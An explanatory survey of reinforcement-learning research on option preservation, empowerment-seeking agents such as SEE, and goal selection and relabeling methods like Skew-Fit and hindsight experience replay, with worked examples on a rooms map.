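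One experiment used a small simulated kitchen where an agent could turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but couldn't undo any step. One source of evidence about the reward strongly favored cake, the other strongly favored toast, and both slightly favored pasta. When the agent considered only reward functions for which cake or toast was best, it made dough, which kept both possible. When it also allowed that both sources might be wrong about their favorites, pasta could be best, so it left the flour alone. Adding the two reward functions together removed the uncertainty, and the agent went on to make cake or toast.

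Too much uncertainty can stop an agent from acting. In another test, both sources favored cake, and most ways of combining them led the agent to bake one. But one method used a broad Gaussian that implied a roughly 22% chance that Alice disliked cake, and with that method the agent didn't bake one.

Keeping the flour makes sense only if the agent may later learn more, whether from Alice or from further thought about what is valuable. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent uncertain how its values would look on closer examination can expect to gain by examining them before it chooses. The paper compares this to option value, since the agent can choose among the parts instead of committing to their average.

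In the kitchen tests, the agent never received more information about the reward. Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied preserving options separately from learning about the reward because existing methods for doing both together required too much computation and worked only in environments where preserving options didn't matter. The penalty, whose weight they set by hand, stood in for information the agent might have received. Without the penalty, an agent that maximized its expected reward would have cooked whichever dish looked best, because it had nothing more to learn. The agent on the rooms map likewise guesses a room when its goal will arrive too late.

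## What do agents do when they are trained to seek options directly?

The household robots prepared for later tasks because their designers gave them a distribution of tasks to prepare for. A designer can also leave out the tasks and reward an agent just for having options. *Scaling Empowered Agents* does this with an algorithm called Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), in much larger worlds than the grids where researchers usually compute empowerment. Because SEE explicitly rewards agents for seeking options, their behavior is a useful comparison for agents trained only on goals.

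### How the algorithm works

SEE trains two policies that take turns controlling the agent in each training episode. The potential policy ($\pi_{\text{pot}}$ in the earlier notation) goes first and receives no code. After a fixed number of steps, the algorithm records the current state $s_0$ and draws a code $z$ at random. The skill policy then follows that code until the episode ends.

The skill policy is trained with the reward from the variational bound, $\log q - \log p$, where $q$ is a classifier that predicts which code the agent is following from $s_0$ and a later state. If the discount weights add up to 1, the average value over codes of the skills that start in $s_0$ is a lower bound on the potential empowerment of $s_0$.

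SEE estimates the average from eight random codes. At the hub of the rooms map, with four perfect skills, the classifier would always be right and each step would be worth $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a room, the classifier could only guess, so the value would be 0. The potential policy receives this estimate as its reward in every state it visits, so it learns to go where the skills are easy to tell apart and to stay there.

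This average has the same form as average goal value, with learned skills in place of goals. The potential policy also has to act before anyone draws the code, like the agent on the rooms map that sees its goal only after its first step. But unlike that agent, which earns reward only for reaching its goal, the potential policy earns reward for the options themselves.

### Where the agents went

The researchers tested SEE on three simulated robot tasks and a survival game. In each, they chose which features of the world to give the classifier as input, and therefore which options counted.

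| Task | What the classifier sees | What the potential policy does | What the skills do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | all 42 features of the scene | walks to the centre of the arena and stays | walk off in different directions |
| AntSoccer | the ball's position | walks to the ball | kick and dribble the ball in different directions |
| BuilderBench | the positions of three blocks | moves a gripper behind the blocks and stays | knock the blocks in different directions |
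| Craftax-Classic | 12 inventory features | gathers materials and makes tools | mine, build, craft and fight |

In the robot tasks, the potential policy had 100 steps and the skill had 300. The ant is a simulated walking robot that starts in the top right of a walled arena. It can do more away from the walls, so we would expect it to go to the centre.

The contrast between the two ant tasks is weaker than it looks. In AntSoccer, the ball starts at the centre and the ant starts four fifths of the way from its usual corner to the centre, so walking to the ball is nearly the same as walking to the centre. The skills show a clearer difference between the tasks, since they move the ball in AntSoccer and the ant in the other task. BuilderBench is also clearer, because the blocks are in a corner and the gripper starts far from them.

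As on the rooms map, the most empowered place can change with the horizon. Ji and colleagues computed potential empowerment in small grids with two halves joined by a narrow door. With a shorter horizon ($\gamma = 0.5$), potential empowerment could be highest in the middle of each half, but with a longer one ($\gamma = 0.95$), the peak moved with the door.

### Two older methods

Mohamed and Rezende had already trained agents to seek empowerment in 2015. Their method, known as VIM, trains a network to guess which sequence of actions took the agent from one state to another. They tested it in small worlds with sequences of five actions. One agent built a wall of bricks to keep out flowing lava, and another learned to escape a predator. In a world with a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door.

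*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu et al., 2020) introduced LatentGCE, which learns an encoding in which the final state is a linear function of the action sequence plus Gaussian noise. Information theory provides an efficient way to compute the capacity of such a channel, so LatentGCE doesn't need to guess the actions. It learned to balance a pendulum upright, which VIM failed to do, and to keep a one-legged hopper standing.

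Neither method did well on the three robot tasks. In Ant, both agents barely moved. In AntSoccer, neither went to the ball consistently, and when the LatentGCE agent did get there, it sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where empowerment should be low. In BuilderBench, both disturbed the blocks but didn't stay near them.

SEE's advantage here is large, but its cause is uncertain. None of VIM's code and only part of LatentGCE's is public, so the researchers had to write their own versions. These reproduced the published results on two simple tasks, which makes a basic mistake less likely. The older methods also measure fixed action sequences, 30 steps long for VIM and 100 for LatentGCE. A walking robot can't do much with a fixed sequence because the actions don't adjust when the robot stumbles. SEE's skills do react, and this may explain much of the difference.

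### Gathering, building and surviving

Craftax-Classic is a fast version of Crafter, a survival game that resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights enemies, and can unlock 22 achievements. SEE's agent received no reward for any of them. Each episode allowed 100 steps for the potential policy and up to 900 for a skill. After a billion steps of training, the agent consistently unlocked 7 or 8 achievements per episode.

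The best earlier result for an agent without task rewards was about 5.5, from the method in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which rewards an agent for reaching states whose futures it can't predict well. The comparison somewhat favors SEE, because its classifier used only the inventory, and many of the achievements consist of collecting or making an item. The step count also leaves out the extra simulation used to train the classifier, about 0.9 steps for every step counted.

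Agents trained on the game's own reward do far better. According to *Craftax* (2024), such an agent reliably gets every achievement after a billion steps except collecting a diamond, which it does fairly often, and eating a plant, which it rarely does. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), an agent trained for ten billion steps still found a diamond in only 35% of episodes. Option-seeking leads an agent to do many useful things in this game, but it doesn't replace a reward for what the designer wants.

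In one episode, the potential policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. The researchers then ran several skills from that state. Among other things, these skills made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace and defeated an enemy. In all four tasks, estimated empowerment rose while the potential policy was in control, and the skills then used up the gain. The researchers describe this pattern as accruing empowerment and then spending it.

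On the rooms map, an agent gains empowerment by going to the hub and loses it by entering a room. The skill policy, which is the closest counterpart here to a goal-trained agent, enters the rooms and so reduces the agent's empowerment.

Early in training, the agent also built shelters by surrounding itself with plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. It learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons, which makes sense because it can't control anything once it dies. To check whether staying alive explained the rest of its behavior, the researchers trained another agent with a reward of 1 for every step it survived. That agent learned to survive but didn't learn the more complex crafting.

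We should be careful with these examples because each comes from a single training run, though the researchers also show selected episodes from the other four runs in which the agent placed tiles around itself. They don't report how often the agent built a shelter or give figures for the comparison with the survival reward. It would also be useful to know how often SEE's agent died, because high scores in this game don't require much caution. The agent in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* ended 69% of its episodes in lava, and 78% of those in which it had found a diamond.

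### Training the two policies separately

Switching from one policy to the other within an episode is necessary. In one test, the researchers trained the policies in separate episodes that began from the same starting state, with the potential policy controlling a quarter of the episodes and the skill policy controlling the rest. The skills were still meaningful from the starting state, but the potential policy no longer went to the centre in Ant or reliably reached the blocks in BuilderBench, and it gained few achievements in Craftax-Classic.

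A likely reason is that the skill policy was not trained from the states the potential policy might reach. The estimate for the centre of the arena is the value of skills that start there. If no skill has started there, the network can only extrapolate from skills that started elsewhere, so the reward the potential policy follows may be badly wrong. With the switch, each skill starts wherever the potential policy has taken the agent, which improves the estimates for the states that policy reaches.

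Even a reward for reaching states with many options therefore wasn't enough until the agent practiced its skills from them.

### When a high estimate means little

SEE's results depend heavily on how it measures whether skills are distinct. Each code is a direction $z$, and a network maps each state to a vector $\phi(s)$. The reward for a skill that started in $s_0$ and has reached $s'$ is

$$\frac{z^\top(\phi(s')-\phi(s_0))}{\tau} \;-\; \log \mathbb{E}_{\tilde z}\left[e^{\tilde z^\top(\phi(s')-\phi(s_0))/\tau}\right]$$

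where $\tilde z$ is a random code and $\tau = 0.1$ sets the scale. The term on the left grows as the agent moves in the direction of its own code. The logarithm is needed for a valid bound on empowerment, but it also penalizes going far in any direction. For example, suppose the codes are directions in a plane and the agent moves exactly in the direction of its code. If the scaled distance increases from 1 to 10, the left-hand term also rises from 1 to 10, but the full reward rises only from 0.76 to 2.06 nats.

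Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) found in *Can a MISL Fly?* that leaving out the logarithm helps skills cover more of the world. SEE leaves it out for the first 30% of training and phases it in over the next 50%. In Craftax-Classic, the agent gained far fewer achievements when the reward included the full logarithm throughout training. It gained the most, more than 9, when the reward never included the logarithm, but then its estimates were no longer bounds on empowerment. So part of what the agent achieved comes from a push to explore, and the version with the most achievements wasn't strictly maximizing empowerment.

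The estimate can also be high when the agent controls very little. In Ant, a classifier trained only on skills from their exact starting states learned to recognize tiny disturbances, and the ant hardly moved. This is a real example of the agent whose 1,024 skills all end within a millimetre of each other. To prevent this, the researchers added noise to the classifier's inputs in the robot tasks, which forced it to ignore small differences. They also trained it on pairs of states from anywhere along a skill's path. That worked better, but the resulting estimate no longer quite matches the definition of empowerment.

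A more flexible classifier led to worse behavior. In AntSoccer, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 for the standard version. In Ant, the more flexible classifier gave higher empowerment estimates even though the agent behaved worse. Conversely, in Craftax-Classic, training on pairs from anywhere along the path made the estimates collapse, but the agent still gained many achievements. The agents' behavior is therefore better evidence than the estimates. The researchers' proof that training improves the bound assumes a perfect classifier, an assumption they say doesn't hold in practice.

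### Paying for options

SEE's potential policy has no goal, and its skill policy has no reward for keeping options open, so neither has to choose between reaching a goal and keeping its options open. The experiments therefore don't include the test from the rooms map, in which an agent with goal $g_1$ gives up some reward to go through the hub.

Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment closer to that test. Their agent was a ball in a box, and a thick wall separated it from its goal. It could take a narrow tunnel in the middle or a wider one that was further from the goal. Empowerment is low in the narrow tunnel, where the agent often bumps into the walls and can't get to many other places within five steps. The reward was

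$$R(s) = \mathbf{1}[s \text{ is the goal}] + \beta\,\mathfrak{E}(s)$$

With $\beta = 0$, the agent gets an ordinary reward for reaching a goal, with no bonus for extra room to move. As the researchers raised $\beta$, the agent increasingly preferred the longer route through the wide tunnel. Safety may be one reason, but another may be that the episode ended at the goal, so a slower agent could collect the bonus for longer.

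## Do goal selection and hindsight relabeling make an agent cover more states?

Zhao and colleagues had to add a bonus before their agent gave up anything for extra room to move. Even without a bonus, an agent that practices many goals might at least visit many parts of its world. How widely an agent spreads its visits over the states it could reach is its state coverage. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2020) analyze it in *Skew-Fit* with the mutual information between the goal $G$ and the state $S$ where an attempt ends:

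$$H(S) - H(S \mid G) = I(S;G) = H(G) - H(G \mid S)$$

Goal training lowers $H(G \mid S)$, the uncertainty about the goal that remains after seeing where the agent ended up. Training can't raise $H(G)$, the entropy of the goals, because that depends only on the distribution the goals are drawn from. If the agent always reaches its goal, $H(G \mid S)$ is zero and its final states have the same entropy as its goals.

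Goal training can therefore widen or narrow coverage. Suppose an untrained agent on the rooms map picks its exits at random. It ends in $g_1$ and $g_2$ in 5/12 of attempts each and in $g_3$ and $g_4$ in 1/12 each, so the entropy of its final location is 1.65 bits. Training on four equally likely goals raises this to 2 bits, but training with the earlier prior, which puts 97% of the goals in $g_1$, lowers it to 0.24 bits.

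To fix this by drawing goals uniformly, the designer has to know which states are possible. When goals are camera images, nobody has a list of the valid ones, and random pixels almost never form a picture of anything. The agent therefore has to take its goals from states it has already seen, which early in training are mostly near its starting point.

### Giving rare states more weight

Skew-Fit starts from the states the agent has seen and gradually evens them out. It repeats three steps:

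1. The agent draws goals from a model $q$ of the states seen so far, tries to reach them, and records the states it visits.
2. The algorithm gives each recorded state $s$ the weight $q(s)^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between −1 and 0, so that rare states count for more.
3. It resamples the recorded states in proportion to these weights and fits a new model to the result. The next goals come from this model.

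For example, suppose 64% of an agent's visits are to $g_1$, 16% each to $g_2$ and $g_3$, and 4% to $g_4$. With $\alpha = -0.5$, a visit to $g_1$ has a weight of $1/\sqrt{0.64} = 1.25$ and a visit to $g_4$ has a weight of 5. If the model is exact and the agent reaches every goal it draws, the goals change as follows:

| | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $g_3$ | $g_4$ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | 64% | 16% | 16% | 4% | 1.44 bits |
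| after one round | 44% | 22% | 22% | 11% | 1.84 bits |
| after two rounds | 34% | 24% | 24% | 17% | 1.96 bits |
| after three rounds | 30% | 25% | 25% | 21% | 1.99 bits |

With $\alpha = -1$ the goals would be uniform after one round. The milder setting is safer when the model's estimates for rare states are unreliable, because errors there greatly affect the weights. With $\alpha = 0$ the percentages would never change.

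Reweighting can't help with a room the agent has never entered, because there are no visits to reweight. Pong and colleagues prove that the goals converge to a uniform distribution, but they assume that every state has some chance of being visited, for instance through random actions. They also assume that the visited states are at least as varied as the goals. Without this second assumption, the agent could ignore even very varied goals and stay where it is.

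Skew-Fit first tested goal setting separately, using a simulated agent that could reach its goals almost perfectly in a square world with four connected rooms. Without reweighting, most of the agent's goals stayed near the start. With reweighting at $\alpha = -1$, its goals soon covered all four rooms almost evenly. So being good at reaching goals didn't make the agent explore. In a later test, a real robot arm learned to open a door from camera images, with no reward for opening it. With Skew-Fit, it succeeded almost every time after five and a half hours. The same method without reweighting had only begun to open the door after five hours.

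### Choosing the rarest goal

A uniform choice among known states can still be slow. If an agent knows 100 squares of a large maze and 10 of them border on unexplored territory, it spends nine attempts in ten on the interior. Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, instead ask which goal would most increase the entropy of everything the agent has reached so far. Once the agent has a long history, the best goal $\hat g$ is the one that maximizes

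$$\mathbb{E}_{g' \sim q(g' \mid \hat g)}\left[-\log p(g')\right]$$

Here $q(g' \mid \hat g)$ is the probability that the agent ends up at $g'$ when it aims for $\hat g$, and $p(g')$ is how often it has reached $g'$ before. The agent should aim for the goal that leads to the rarest outcomes on average.

With the visits from the first row of the table, reaching $g_4$ scores $\log_2(1/0.04) = 4.64$ bits, reaching $g_2$ scores 2.64 and reaching $g_1$ scores 0.64. But if the agent misses $g_4$ half of the time and ends up in $g_1$, aiming for $g_4$ averages (4.64 + 0.64)/2 = 2.64 bits, the same as going to $g_2$. So a rare goal is a good choice only if the agent has a decent chance of reaching it.

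An agent usually can't predict where it will end up when it aims for a new goal, so the algorithm chooses from goals the agent has reached before. It draws 100 of them, discards those that now look too difficult, and picks the rarest of the rest. Once the agent reaches that goal, it acts more randomly, which tends to take it somewhere new.

Pitis and colleagues tested this on two mazes and two robot-arm tasks, with three runs each. In one maze, their agents reached the far corner after about 2,000 episodes. None of the other selection rules they tried solved that maze within a million steps, including one that drew goals roughly uniformly from everything reached so far.

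A version of the algorithm gradually switches to the designer's goals once the agent's experience overlaps with them. Wide coverage helped the agent find those goals, but after the switch the entropy of the states it reached went down again, because it was practicing a narrower set of goals.

### How far to aim

Skew-Fit and the rarest-goal rule both choose among past states. Goal-Conditioned Empowerment, the part of *Hierarchical Empowerment* that learns which goals to use, instead adjusts the boundaries of a box and draws goals uniformly from inside it. The box is chosen to maximize

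$$H(G) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \mathcal{N}(g;\, s_n,\, \sigma^2 I)\right]$$

where $s_n$ is the state in which the attempt ends. The entropy $H(G)$ is larger for a larger box. The other term is the Gaussian reward of ordinary goal training, and it falls when the box includes goals that the agent can't reach.

For example, suppose an agent on a line can reach any point within 1 metre of its start, and $\sigma$ is 10 centimetres. If a goal is further away, the agent gets as close as it can. Extending the box from 1 metre to 2 metres on each side would add 0.69 nats of entropy, but the misses would subtract 8.3 nats on average. The best box extends about 1.14 metres on each side, slightly beyond the agent's reach.

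Training alternates between having the policy practice on goals inside and just outside the box and adjusting the box to fit what the policy can now reach. In the simulated ant task, an agent with four levels, each setting goals for the one below, learned skills that covered more than a hundred times as much area as those learned by earlier methods. But the method needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, and a box is a poor fit for some environments. In a winding corridor, a box large enough to contain both ends would also contain large areas of wall.

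Kim, Lee and Choi view Skew-Fit and several related methods as curricula, or ways of ordering the goals that an agent practices. In *Variational Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (Kim, Lee and Choi, 2023), the reward comes from the guess in the variational bound, and the curriculum comes from the goal distribution and how it changes over time. We can compare the other methods above in the same way:

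| Method | Where the agent's next goal comes from |
|---|---|
| ordinary goal training | the designer's fixed prior |
| sampling past states | states in proportion to past visits |
| Skew-Fit | past states, with more weight on rare ones |
| maximum entropy gain | the rarest past state that seems achievable |
| Goal-Conditioned Empowerment | a box that grows with the agent's abilities |
| Kim and colleagues' method | rare past states for which value estimates disagree |

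Kim and colleagues' own method trains several value networks and favors goals on which their predictions differ. These goals are usually neither mastered nor out of reach. Kim and colleagues prove that this raises the entropy of visited states faster than choosing goals uniformly, provided that the networks' predictions differ more for rarely visited states. If the agent sometimes misses its goals, the proof also assumes that the method picks goals leading to familiar states less often than a uniform choice would.

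It also learned faster in the experiments than an agent that could draw goals uniformly from the whole state space from the start. So setting uniform goals isn't necessarily the fastest way to achieve uniform coverage.

### What relabeling changes

Hindsight relabeling, which Choi and colleagues applied to DIAYN, is easy to confuse with goal selection. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known form of relabeling, for tasks that reward the agent only if it succeeds. If an agent with the goal $g_3$ reaches $g_1$ instead, it can still learn from the attempt how to reach $g_1$.

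*GCHR* (2025) gives a compact definition. For step $t$ of an attempt that ended at step $T$, the possible new goals are

$$\{\phi(s_{t'}) : t \le t' \le T\}$$

where $\phi$ turns a state into the goal it satisfies. A common choice is to pick one of these at random for 80% of the training data, according to *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024).

Relabeling changes which goals the agent learns from, but not how its next goal is chosen. Pitis and colleagues split goal training into separate procedures, including one that selects a goal before the attempt and another that relabels the data afterwards. The relabeled goals depend on which states the agent already reaches. The untrained agent from the beginning of this section ends up in $g_1$ five times as often as in $g_3$, so relabeling with the final state gives it five times as many examples for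 $g_1$, even if the designer asks for both equally often.

Relabeling can still widen coverage. The agent enters $g_3$ by luck in one attempt in twelve, and relabeling turns every such visit into a training example of how to reach it. When the designer next asks for $g_3$, the agent is more likely to succeed, and its coverage moves from 1.65 bits towards the 2 bits of the goal prior. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes this as an implicit curriculum. The relabeled goals are easy at first and get closer to the designer's goals as the agent improves.

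The curriculum stalls if the designer's goals are too far away. In a maze where the agent has to pick the right one of four exits ten times in a row, random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. All the relabeled goals come from the area near the start, and the agent gets very good at moving around there. Pitis and colleagues found a similar limit with a robot arm that had to lift a box. As they raised the target height, an agent that used relabeling and random exploration could no longer learn the task in a reasonable time.

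When the system also draws the agent's next goals from the states it has reached, without reweighting, the agent mostly practices what it already does most, and its habits become entrenched. In Pitis and colleagues' mazes, such an agent kept choosing goals near the start, which they call a "rich get richer" problem. Pong and colleagues saw the same problem in their simulated door task, where the goal images chosen without Skew-Fit's reweighting always showed a closed door.

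Changing only the training data doesn't solve this. Pitis and colleagues tested a method that replays rarely achieved goals more often but doesn't change how the agent chooses its next goal. It helped the robot arm somewhat, probably because the network generalized from the rare examples. It didn't help in the maze, where the gap between the agent's experience and the target was larger.

### Learning about every goal at once

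*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, by Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), relabels every step with every goal, so there is no need to choose among them. An agent that walks to the supermarket may pass the dentist and a road to the gym, and it can learn something about each of these destinations from the same walk. Relabeling with every goal is normally far too slow, but their network, LEO, takes only the state as input and outputs a value for every combination of goal and action, so a single update covers every goal.

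The tests of LEO used a version of the survival game Craftax with 512 goals, from standing next to a tree to making a diamond pickaxe. LEO ran 34% slower than training on one goal at a time, and 264 times faster than relabeling with every goal. It beat the standard methods on the full game but not on a simpler version with 136 goals. It also did worse on some easy goals, since the network has to compute outputs for all goals before one is chosen. Training an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside LEO largely fixed the problem with easy goals.

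The agent's goals still come from a uniform draw over the list, so LEO doesn't direct exploration. But if the agent achieves a hard goal while pursuing another, LEO forms a rough estimate of how to achieve it again. When that goal next comes up, the estimate may be good enough for the agent to succeed on purpose, and the ordinary network can then learn from the success. Matthews and colleagues observed this sequence. This process helps only with goals that the agent achieves by accident at least once.

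### Ten skills in one room

*Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott et al., 2020) shows that learning skills by maximizing mutual information often doesn't make an agent cover many states. The agent earns less reward in new states than in familiar ones, which is also why *Variational Intrinsic Control* explored poorly. With $N$ equally likely codes, the reward is $\log N$ where the classifier gives the correct code probability 1, but 0 in a new state where it gives every code the same probability.

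With ten skills, the agent can earn $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats per step by going to ten different places in one room, as much as it could by going to ten different rooms.

In their experiments, ten skills in a maze with narrow passages mostly stayed in the room where they began. The agents hardly went anywhere that a policy with random weights hadn't already been. In a trained network, the reward for new states isn't exactly zero, because the classifier generalizes to places the agent has never visited. Going there might then earn as much reward as staying, but not more.

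Campos and colleagues solve the problem by exploring first, then deciding which part of the explored world each skill should cover, and then training the skills. This worked in a simple maze, but their exploration method failed in a maze with narrow passages, where they supplied evenly spread states themselves. They kept the same mutual information objective, so the improvement came from fixing the distribution of states in advance, much as Skew-Fit's came from changing the distribution of goals.

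Goal training is less prone to this failure because an agent whose goal is in another room gets no reward for reaching a corner of the first room. But the agent may never receive such a goal, or may never reach it.

### Exploring with a single goal

So far, wider coverage has required more varied goals, but Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025) report an exception in *A Single Goal Is All You Need*. They trained agents on four difficult tasks, such as putting a peg in a hole with a robot arm, and gave each agent the same hard goal in every attempt. On the arm tasks, a random policy never succeeded in 600,000 attempts. Their agents first succeeded after about 3,200 to 15,900 attempts, depending on the task, and did much better than agents that practiced a range of easy and hard goals.

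Before its first success, an agent typically learned to move the arm, then push the object, then pick it up. It also did things with no obvious use, like punching the lid of a box until it flipped over.

If the goal never varies, $H(G)$ is zero, and so is the mutual information between the goal and the final state. All the variety in the agent's final states is then in $H(S \mid G)$, the part that goal training would eventually reduce. So an agent can reach many different final states without those states carrying any information about its goal.

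The agents collected data with one goal, but Liu and colleagues trained the policy on many goals, taken from later states in the recorded attempts, as in hindsight relabeling. Training on the single goal alone made performance worse. The method also depended on contrastive learning, which trains a network to identify which future states follow from a given state and action. The usual design compares two learned vectors. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with a single network that took the state, action and future state together as input, the advantage of collecting data with a single goal disappeared.

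Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. Let $\psi(s)$ be the learned vector for state $s$. Under an assumption about how well the contrastive training has worked, they prove that the policy maximizes a discounted sum of

$$\psi(s)^\top \psi(g)$$

which measures how similar each visited state looks to the goal. At the beginning, all states look much like the goal. Contrastive training has to tell the visited states apart, and whatever they all have in common is no help with this. Since the vectors have a fixed length, training gradually removes the common part, which includes the resemblance to the goal. Unvisited states keep their resemblance, so the agent goes there next. Once it finds the goal, the states on the successful path become similar to it and the agent starts to repeat that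 path.

The evidence for this mechanism is fairly good. In a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle that used no neural network, frequently visited states became less similar to the goal before the first successes and more similar afterwards. When Bastankhah and colleagues gave one patch of a maze the same vector as the goal, the agent often detoured to it, even in attempts where it reached the real goal. When they drew goals uniformly in a four-room world, visited states did not become less similar to the goal, so the agent explored poorly.

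It is less clear how far the mechanism extends. The agent without a neural network still explored all four rooms when given a goal that didn't exist. But when Liu and colleagues gave a neural network agent an impossible goal in a maze, it headed for the goal, got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored.

These agents explore because the goal might be somewhere they haven't looked. In Liu and colleagues' arm tasks, the number of new positions levelled off once the agent could reliably succeed, as we would expect if it were searching only for the goal.

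### Wide coverage and open options

State coverage describes where an agent goes over thousands of attempts, but preserving options is a choice it makes within a single attempt. An agent that reaches all four rooms equally often covers the rooms as widely as possible, even if it takes the direct door when its goal is $g_1$ and ends every attempt in a room it can't leave.

Maximizing coverage gives an agent no reason to avoid dead ends. Dead ends and hubs count equally toward the entropy of visited states, and because the environment resets after each attempt, the agent loses nothing by getting stuck. In the block-stacking task of Pitis and colleagues, performance got worse after about 5 million steps because the agent had begun to pursue goals beyond the edge of the table. Their rule favors rare outcomes, such as a block on the floor, even though the arm can probably do less with the block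 there. They warn that an agent that sets its own goals without constraints may set unsafe ones.

Poor coverage can look like a preference for keeping options open. Suppose an agent on the rooms map has only reached $g_1$ through the hub and has never tried the direct door. It will keep going through the hub when its goal is $g_1$, and an observer might conclude that it likes to keep its options open. If it explores more and finds the direct door, it will stop taking the detour.

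Coverage does matter for an agent that has to move before it knows its goal. The hub was the best first step for such an agent because it could then pick the right door. If the agent has never learned which door leads where, it has to pick at random, and it does better to guess a room at the start. Wider practice would give it a reason to go to the hub by teaching it where the doors lead.

An agent that sees its goal from the start has no such reason, even if it has also learned about every other goal. At each step, LEO's network estimates the value of all 512 goals. Averaging the best value for each goal would estimate the state's average goal value, which an agent should maximize while it waits for a goal. But LEO's agent always has a goal, so it uses only the values for that goal.

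## How does the choice of goal space decide which options count?

LEO's designers wrote the list of 512 goals that its agent practiced. If none of those goals had needed iron, having iron nearby would not have raised a state's average value across the list. So average goal value, and any incentive it creates to keep options open, depends on how designers specify the goals.

Hindsight relabeling already needed a function $\phi$ that turns a state into the goal it satisfies. For a robot that moves a cube, $\phi(s)$ might be the cube's position, leaving out the gripper, the joint speeds and everything else in the scene. The goal space is the set of values that $\phi$ can take. An observer who sees only $\phi(S)$ can never learn more about the agent's code than one who sees the full state:

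$$I(Z;S) = I(Z;\phi(S)) + I(Z;S \mid \phi(S)) \;\ge\; I(Z;\phi(S))$$

The middle expression splits the information in the state into the information in the features and what the rest of the state adds once the features are known. The second part can't be negative, so the features can't contain more information than the full state. This is the data-processing inequality.

It holds for every set of skills, including the best one, so we can define empowerment relative to a goal space and know that it never exceeds potential empowerment:

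$$\mathcal{E}_\phi(s_0) = \max_p \max_\pi I^\pi(Z;\phi(S_+) \mid S_0 = s_0) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0)$$

If $\phi$ encodes only which room the agent is in, the dial with sixteen settings adds nothing to $\mathcal{E}_\phi$. SEE involved a choice of this kind, since its classifier received either the whole scene or only the ball's position.

### Painting the rooms

Suppose two rooms on the map are red, two are blue, and each goal is a color. The agent succeeds in any room of the right color, and both colors are equally likely. Two-step empowerment relative to colors is 1 bit at both the start and the hub, down from 2 bits for rooms. Whether the hub is still better than the start depends on which rooms share a color. The table gives the average goal value with $\gamma = 0.9$.

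| The agent stands at | Goals are rooms | $g_1, g_2$ red and $g_3, g_4$ blue | $g_1, g_3$ red and $g_2, g_4$ blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| hub $h$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| start $s$ | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.9 |
| any room | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are both red, the agent can reach a blue room only through the hub, so the hub keeps its advantage. If $g_1$ is red and $g_2$ is blue, the agent can reach either color directly from the start, and the hub is no better. An optimal agent that sees its goal from the beginning goes through the hub in half its attempts in the first case and in none in the second.

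The hub can still be useful under the second painting if the agent learns the goal color after its first step. It can't wait at the start, so it must choose between the hub, worth 0.81, and a guess, worth 0.45. If it could wait there for one step, waiting would also be worth 0.81, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the hub. With rooms as goals, waiting at the start would be worth only 0.77. If all four rooms were red, the agent should enter the nearest one.

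### Letting the agent find out what it can control

A designer who doesn't know which features matter could put all of them into the goal and let training decide how much each should count. Choi and colleagues tried this in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Ordinary goal training uses a Gaussian guess with the same fixed spread in every dimension. They let training adjust the spread $\sigma_i$ of each dimension $i$, so that its contribution to the reward, up to a constant, is

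$$-\frac{(z_i - s_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} - \log \sigma_i$$

For a given average squared miss, this is largest when $\sigma_i^2$ equals that average. The spread therefore grows in dimensions where the agent usually misses by a lot, and errors in those dimensions then count for less.

Choi and colleagues tested learned variances on a point that could move in two directions. One direction had no wind, while in the other a random force between −40 and 40 pushed the point at every step. The learned variance was 0.368 in the calm direction and 1.648 in the windy one. Their reward for this case divides each error by the variance in that direction, so a miss in the calm direction lowers the reward about 4.5 times as much as an equal miss in the windy one. In a version with ten dimensions and increasingly strong wind, the agent learned to reach goals in the calm dimension faster than an agent that weighted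 all dimensions equally.

Giving a low weight to dimensions where the agent misses a lot works well when the misses come from something practice can't overcome, such as wind. But an agent also misses a lot in dimensions it hasn't yet learned to control, and a low weight could leave it with little reason to practice controlling them.

The method also doesn't account for whether a feature matters. Suppose the goal includes the setting of the dial. The agent can set the dial exactly, so its errors on it are tiny, and training would make the dial one of the most heavily weighted features.

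### Removing noise is easier than removing the dial

More recently, Bastankhah and colleagues used empowerment to learn which features of the state to represent. They divide a state into features that the agent can control, features that it can't control but that affect what it can do, and all other features. On the rooms map, these might be the agent's location, a timetable that locks and unlocks the doors, and a flickering lamp. They prove that an agent can maximize its empowerment while ignoring the lamp. If the agent also learns no more than it needs to identify its skills, its representation leaves the lamp out.

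One set of experiments added noise to a maze, a simulated ant and camera images of a kitchen. The learned representation varied at least a thousand times more with the real features than with the noise, and agents that learned tasks from it earned more reward than agents that learned from the raw, noisy observations. The noise was random and had no effect on the task, so the distinction between relevant and irrelevant features was fairly clear.

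The representation has to keep the timetable as well as the location. *CF-JEPA* (2026), a method for learning a world model from recorded trajectories, instead splits the state into controllable and uncontrollable parts and chooses actions using only the controllable part. This works for irrelevant background movement, but not for things that interfere with the task, such as an object blocking the camera's view.

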